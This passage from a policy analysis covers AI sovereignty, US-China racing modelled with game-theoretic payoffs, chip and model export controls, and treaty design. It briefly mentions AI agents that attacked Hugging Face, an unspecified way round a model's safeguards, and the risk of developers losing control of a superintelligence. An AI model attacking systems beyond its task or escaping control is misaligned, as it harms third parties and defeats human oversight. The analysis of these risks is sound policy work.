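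Ito (2026) argues in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* that a model's lead can disappear within months, so a government that spends tens of billions of dollars on one may own something ordinary by the time it is ready. He thinks the government would do better to learn how to test many models, combine them and switch between them. Restricting its access to one model would then achieve little. Ito is chairman of the Japanese developer Sakana AI and so has a commercial interest in how governments spend, but his reasoning does not depend on his company succeeding. The weakness in his argument is that the American alternatives could all become unavailable at once.

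Abecassis and colleagues worry mainly about the remaining alternative, open-weight models. They expect security agencies to stop companies from publishing models that could help people make weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. The best open model might then fall years behind the frontier, and governments that had planned to rely on it would have neither a good substitute nor the engineers to build one. A frontier project takes years, so governments would have to start one before they knew whether they needed it. Even if the project fell short of the frontier, it would leave them with data centres, trained staff and a stronger negotiating position.

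That is a good reason to pay for skills and machines that are useful in either case, but a weaker reason to pay for frontier training itself. A project well short of the frontier would give its members little they could not have obtained from open-weight models, unless developers had stopped publishing them. The case for joint training therefore depends on predicting both that the leaders will pull far ahead and that a partnership could keep up with them.

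The evidence on whether leaders are pulling ahead is mixed. The shrinking lag in cyber ability and the falling cost of older capabilities favour followers. But the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag leaves followers twice as far behind in capability. Leaders that use AI to speed up their own research could widen the gap this way even if followers copied each advance as quickly as before.

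How much the gap matters also depends on the task. Translations and tax returns only have to meet a fixed standard, so an older model will often do. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the same is true of much defensive cyber work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first. A company competing with foreign rivals may find a slightly worse model good enough to use but still lose customers because of it.

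When a state faces an opponent, how capable its models need to be depends on how capable the opponent's are. The United States Studies Centre argues that national security agencies need the best models quickly, for finding malware or supporting troops in battle. Kimi K3 did not fully exploit any of the 41 flaws, which shows what a weaker model might miss. If an attacker's model can find a way into a government's software six months before the defender's can, the software is exposed for those six months. For common programs such as browsers, someone with a better model may find and fix the flaw for everyone, but nobody outside the country is likely to check the software in its tax system or weapons. A state could reduce this risk most cheaply by negotiating frontier access for a few security teams and running open models for everyone else.

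AISI's figures can also be used to test whether followers are keeping up. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models as capable as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 should have appeared between August and November 2026. A national frontier model would be harder to justify if they arrived on schedule, whereas the case for states to pool their resources would be stronger if they took until well into 2027.

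## How refusal shapes competition between the United States and China

If the United States or China refuses a safety arrangement, the other has to decide whether to limit its own AI development alone, whereas a small state's refusal changes little for the leading developers. Each government therefore judges a proposed limit partly by what its rival would do, and a government that is seriously afraid of AI may still decide that it has to keep racing.

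### The security dilemma and relative gains

A state that arms to defend itself can frighten a neighbour into arming too, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and observers cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits this description well because a model that can find flaws in its owner's software can usually find them in other people's.

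Anthropic offered its Mythos model for cyber defence, but concern about American models such as Mythos seems to have strengthened Beijing's efforts to protect its own AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). By July 2026 Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

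Rivals also care about relative gains. Suppose a treaty would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. Both would gain, but the American lead would shrink by 2. If Washington subtracts k for each unit of lead it loses, the treaty is worth 3 − 2k to it, and it will refuse once k is above 1.5. Frontier AI is close to a two-state contest. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states and fades as more take part, since a state that falls behind one partner may gain on the others.

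The more weight a government gives to staying ahead of its rival, the less a shared danger will influence it. A government that cared only about its relative position would be indifferent to a disaster that hurt both sides equally, though no government is that single-minded.

### What the leader and the follower want to protect

AsiaOne reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. A lead of a few months gives defenders time to repair flaws before a rival's model can find them. It also lets a developer delay a release for testing without falling behind.

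By this reasoning, the United States would waste its lead if it stopped alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after a purely American pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the present American lead at around seven months.

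This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it barely applies to stopping together. It also depends on the leader using some of its lead for safety. If American developers use every spare month to train a larger model, the lead may still help them against China, but it won't make their own systems safer.

The country that is behind in AI objects that a limit agreed today would make the current ranking permanent. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States in November 2026 of overstretching the concept of national security and unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. An official who believes this will suspect that an American proposal to cap AI training has the same purpose as the chip export controls. China made a similar objection to the nuclear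 test ban in 1964.

An equal cap on training might not preserve China's inferiority, and each side could sincerely believe that the cap favours the other. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing AI. American companies would keep the stronger models they had already trained, and with about seven times China's computing power they could run many more copies. But they could no longer use that power to train larger models, which is the advantage China finds hardest to match. Chinese developers could meanwhile keep closing the gap through better methods, unless the treaty also restricted research.

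The leading state could compensate the follower for giving up one dangerous kind of technology by sharing other discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* models such a pact, which is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. The exchange resembles the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but American policy is moving towards sharing less with China.

### A race with a shared danger

A simple game with invented numbers shows how far fear of a catastrophe can deter states from racing. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average payoff of 2.5. If one or both race, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves each with −50 instead.

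- Racing alone is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p.
- Holding back while the other races is worth −5(1 − p) − 50p, or −5 − 45p.
- An even race is worth 2.5(1 − p) − 50p, or 2.5 − 52.5p.

A state that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back if 4 is greater than 10 − 60p, which is true when p is above 10 per cent. The states are then in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if it can count on the other to hold back. If p is below 10 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

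But a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because its payoff from racing, 2.5 − 52.5p, is higher than its payoff from stopping, −5 − 45p, for every p below 100 per cent. Stopping would give up its chance of winning without making it safer, since the danger is present as soon as one side races.

| p | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
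|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 4 | 7 | −7.25 | −0.125 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | −9.5 | −2.75 | 100% |
| 20% | 4 | −2 | −14 | −8 | 50% |
| 30% | 4 | −8 | −18.5 | −13.25 | 30% |
| 50% | 4 | −20 | −27.5 | −23.75 | 14% |

At a risk of 20 per cent, two frightened governments can both act reasonably and still end up with payoffs of −8 each, when they could have had 4 each. Each holds back from racing only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. A public statement of concern does not provide that confidence, because a government that planned to race would make the same statement.

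Differences of opinion about the risk from AI make competition between the United States and China worse. If the United States puts the risk at 5 per cent and China puts it at 30 per cent, the United States will race whatever China does. China can foresee this, so it will race too, despite its greater fear. Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" therefore weakens the hope that Chinese caution will lead to restraint.

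The leader may also expect to win. If the United States thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would value a race at 7 − 57p. This is more than the treaty's value of 4 when p is below about 5.3 per cent, so the United States would then turn down even a treaty with perfect verification. China would value the same race at −2 − 48p, so it would always prefer the treaty.

Monitoring can make restraint stable even when the danger of a race is too low to do so alone. Suppose each state holds back but watches the other, and has a probability t of discovering a secret race early enough to join it on equal terms. At a risk of 5 per cent, cheating is then worth 7 − 7.125t. Once t exceeds 42 per cent, this is less than 4, the value of mutual restraint. The two states would still have to move to mutual restraint from a race already under way.

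The weakest assumption is that one racer is as dangerous as two, because competition probably makes developers more careless. If the risk were 20 per cent with one racer and more than about 31 per cent with two, a state would do better to drop out, even though its rival would win. Arguments for unilateral restraint depend on competition raising the risk by roughly this much, and nobody has measured how much it does.

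### Whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer

In that game the risk is fixed, but real developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

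Suppose each team knows every team's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, its probability of avoiding disaster. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that safety level, or full safety if its lead is large enough. A close race is therefore much more dangerous than a lopsided one. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

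Armstrong and colleagues derive the risk under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest in every row when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell when cutting corners would win. When teams know their own strength, sharing that information can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk in the third row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters relatively little.

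Extra competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent in the second row rises to 67 per cent. If several middle powers built their own frontier models because they feared being cut off, they could make the race riskier for everyone, including themselves.

In the model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. In their two-state race, a parameter m, the "decisiveness" of the race, determines how reliably the better performance wins. When m is low, the state with the weaker research programme can win by luck. A state ahead by 0.5 wins about 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and more than 99 per cent if m is 10.

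They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small shortcut is more likely to change the result. When capabilities are public, states may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or learn that they are close and cut safety to win. The first effect is larger except in highly decisive races, so openness usually makes the race safer than if each state knows only its own strength. They find that the risk is greater if the losing state can also cause a disaster, because each state's caution then protects everyone but lowers only its own chance of winning.

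The Manhattan Project shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The United States and China already know a lot about each other's commercial models. British and American tests of Kimi K3, for instance, showed that the Chinese model was clearly behind but close enough to worry a leader. Whether such knowledge is dangerous depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is highly decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes much recent progress in AI. But followers copy advances within months, so the race may not be very decisive.

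These results concern disclosure of capability, not compliance. A government can learn from a pass-or-fail check whether its rival is keeping a limit without learning how far along the rival is. On these models, this kind of transparency is the least likely to start a sprint.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to discourage racing without relying on trust or inspectors. It describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state sought overwhelming superiority in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, and could escalate to cyberattacks on power stations or even missile strikes on data centres. Because each state knows this, none should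 try.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that much of this deterrent already exists because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make the likely steps of escalation known in advance, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

In the game above, sabotage would work by making it less rewarding to race alone. At a catastrophe risk of 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 7. If sabotage stopped the racer with probability d and left it with nothing, racing alone would be worth 7(1 − d), which is less than 4 once d is above 43 per cent.

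A bid for AI dominance would be much harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because it would look like earlier commercial training runs, only larger. The two governments would need to agree on the point at which AI development becomes unacceptable, and if a better algorithm were enough to reach that point, spies might not notice until too late. A threat with no clear trigger can fail to deter, or can lead to an attack on a project that was never meant as a bid for dominance.

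Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. A developer can store copies of its weights elsewhere, repair the damage and start again, so the attacker would have to keep attacking. Covert methods also work less well as a deterrent because a state that explains what it has planted in its rival's systems helps the rival remove it. Threats of missile strikes are easier to make public but much harder to believe, because few governments would risk a war with a nuclear power over a training run whose result they could not predict.

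Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a government expecting sabotage might also blame its rival for these accidents. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had instead reached a Chinese laboratory's training cluster, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was seeing an American accident or the first step of the strategy.

The strategy also discourages inspection. A government that fears a rival might bomb its data centres has good reason to bury them, disperse them and keep their locations secret. A threat meant to work in a crisis would therefore make verification harder in peacetime.

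Mutual deterrence is least useful against a developer that loses control of its own system. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rivals might sabotage a project they thought was about to win, but they would have less reason to attack one that seemed ordinary, even though its developer could still lose control of it.

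### How chip and model restrictions feed one another

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting American chips in other countries, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this practice.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed per chip assumed earlier for a 10,000-chip site, 750 chips would take 154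 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run models and do modest training, but not enough to keep up with the frontier.

The rule applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting too much capacity to a Chinese customer, it needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates as well as Singapore and the four other countries named in most reports, but deals that involve only preapproved companies are exempt.

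A month earlier, China had proposed export controls of its own. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including language models, agents, computing clusters and the design of advanced chips. The draft would restrict exports of the weights and source code of models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Chinese law defines important data broadly, as information that might endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked.

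The draft's exemptions are wide. Chinese companies could keep serving foreigners through apps and websites, whereas Washington had cut off this kind of remote use in June. The draft does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and new open-source exports would get simplified procedures, such as automatic licences.

For a state seeking independence, China's exemption for remote use is the less valuable of the two. Remote users would be as dependent as Fable's users were, and Beijing would gain a say over new copies of closed models' weights. Much now depends on whether Beijing really grants licences automatically for open weights. If it stopped, the open-weight models that most governments can afford as a fallback would become outdated, with nothing to replace them.

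### What the evidence shows about cause

The sequence of these measures is consistent with a spiral in which each side's restrictions provoke the next, but the reported motives only partly match that pattern.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| June | The United States cuts off foreign users of Fable and Mythos 5 | A way round Fable's safeguards, and possibly a quarrel with Anthropic |
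| July | China discusses limits on foreign access to its models | Concern about American models such as Mythos, and control of its own technology |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on AI technologies | Preventing misuse, and protecting industries in which China is strong |
| 16 November | The United States restricts rented computing power | Closing a gap in its controls, and criticism of the Commerce Department over smuggling |
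| 17 November | China threatens countermeasures | The American rule |

The best evidence for the spiral comes from the July report, which links Beijing's discussions to American models, and from China's warning in November. The commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet no countermeasure had followed by the time Trump and Xi met two days later. China also reacted this way in 2020, when it added algorithms to its list of controlled technologies after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

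Other facts suggest that China would have wanted controls anyway. The October draft also covers 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones, and concern about Mythos cannot explain the solar restrictions. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant on China, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that Beijing was targeting industries in which it holds a growing edge. A country with valuable technology has a reason to control it even if other countries have imposed no restrictions.

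The American rule does not appear to have been a reply to China's draft. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) attributes the rule to pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reports that his department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. It also notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned earlier in November.

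Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar, made a similar diagnosis in an interview for Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, blaming domestic political pressure and struggles between departments. Global Times is a state outlet, and it suits Beijing to portray American policy as confused. But the Commerce Department said that it had issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual enough to support Chen's view.

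Some of the feedback comes from each state's own earlier measures. Washington restricted chips, Chinese companies rented them abroad, and Washington then restricted rental. This cycle could continue without any retaliation from Beijing. Not every change tightens controls. The November rule also formally repealed an earlier framework, which the government had never enforced, that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models.

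The claim that chip controls push China to build its own chips is plausible but hard to prove. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. He also thought China was probably many years behind, though as an official defending the controls, he had a reason to say so. Huawei's output is far too small to have replaced Nvidia's.

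Rental may also explain the missing orders. Until November, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, some of them better than the H200, so they had less need to buy. If H200 orders rise during 2027 as the new rule removes that rented capacity, rental was probably depressing demand. If orders stay low, either Chinese buyers have real alternatives or Beijing is discouraging purchases. Even then, the controls would have strengthened an existing policy, since China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022.

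### What rivals can still agree on

Rivalry makes agreements harder to reach, but Trump and Xi still reached an understanding in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions, on the same day that the chip rule took effect.

Some precautions are worth taking without any agreement. Suppose both states in the earlier game are racing with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, which gives each an expected payoff of −8. If one state could cut the risk to 15 per cent by testing its models more thoroughly, its expected payoff would rise to −5.375. The testing would be worthwhile unless it reduced that state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to below about 29 per cent. Protecting weights from theft is even easier to justify, because it also keeps them from the rival.

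This holds only if one state's caution reduces the total risk by that much. If most of the danger comes from the other side's laboratories, a careful state pays for tests that barely protect it. In that case, an agreement helps by making each side's caution depend on the other's.

Rules about incidents are also fairly easy for rivals to accept, because a false alarm harms both and a warning reveals little about how to build a model, but the rules need precise terms. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans must make. He said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. The two governments could write such scenarios together without sharing any code.

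Limits on development are much harder, and one way to approach them is a conditional treaty, which binds no state until the states that matter have joined and inspectors are in place. In the game, a state that signs such a treaty never holds back alone. If its rival stays out, both keep racing as they would have anyway, and if its rival joins, each gets a payoff of 4.

If a treaty cannot take effect until certain states ratify it, any one of them can block it. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. An AI treaty that needed only those two countries would avoid most of this problem but would leave all other states outside it.

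Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to limit AI training for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which could later admit other members. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

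The chip limit is better at preventing large violations than small ones. At the same assumed speed, 16 hidden chips could perform more than 10²² operations without permission in about a week, but would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because these would let developers achieve more with less computation. This restriction may be the hardest part for either government to accept, since checking compliance would involve interviewing the researchers whose knowledge each most wants to protect.

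Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages. The November rule already requires some records similar to those a treaty would need, though for other reasons. Companies using the American exemption must report each month how many chips they ship to the five countries and who will use them, and data centres must find out who owns their customers. These records now go only to Washington, so Beijing sees them as a means of enforcing controls against China.

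### Leaving a treaty, and states that never join

A government will hesitate to accept limits on a technology this uncertain if it cannot withdraw later. An exit clause makes signing easier, but if leaving is too easy, the treaty gives the other side little assurance.

Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly specify how a single state may leave. For AI, he recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would decide the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice.

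He bases the four months on how fast a state outside the treaty could catch up. The quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members who saw one going up would have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. The interwar naval treaty required two years' notice, which suited ships that took years to build.

If the treaty leaves chips in use for serving customers, the United States or China could switch them to training much faster than a newcomer could build a site. Notice of withdrawal would help the other side only if the departing state waited for the notice period to expire. Members would therefore also need to detect a sudden switch to training or make one physically difficult, for example by keeping the connections between groups of chips slow.

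States that never join a US-Chinese halt are a problem even if both great powers comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next-closest developers would catch up with the two countries in perhaps a couple of years. Better algorithms would help them by reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years. A country with a modest national computing centre, built in case the United States cut it off, could then train it.

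The draft treaty offers such states security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and threatens sanctions and chip restrictions if they do not. As a last resort, its members could disrupt a dangerous project, so these states would again face the threat of sabotage, now from the United States and China together.

The offer would raise the same doubt for many governments as assured access does now. Today a state that loses access to an American model can turn to a Chinese one, partly because Washington and Beijing are rivals. If the two governed frontier AI jointly, they could withdraw access to both countries' models at once.
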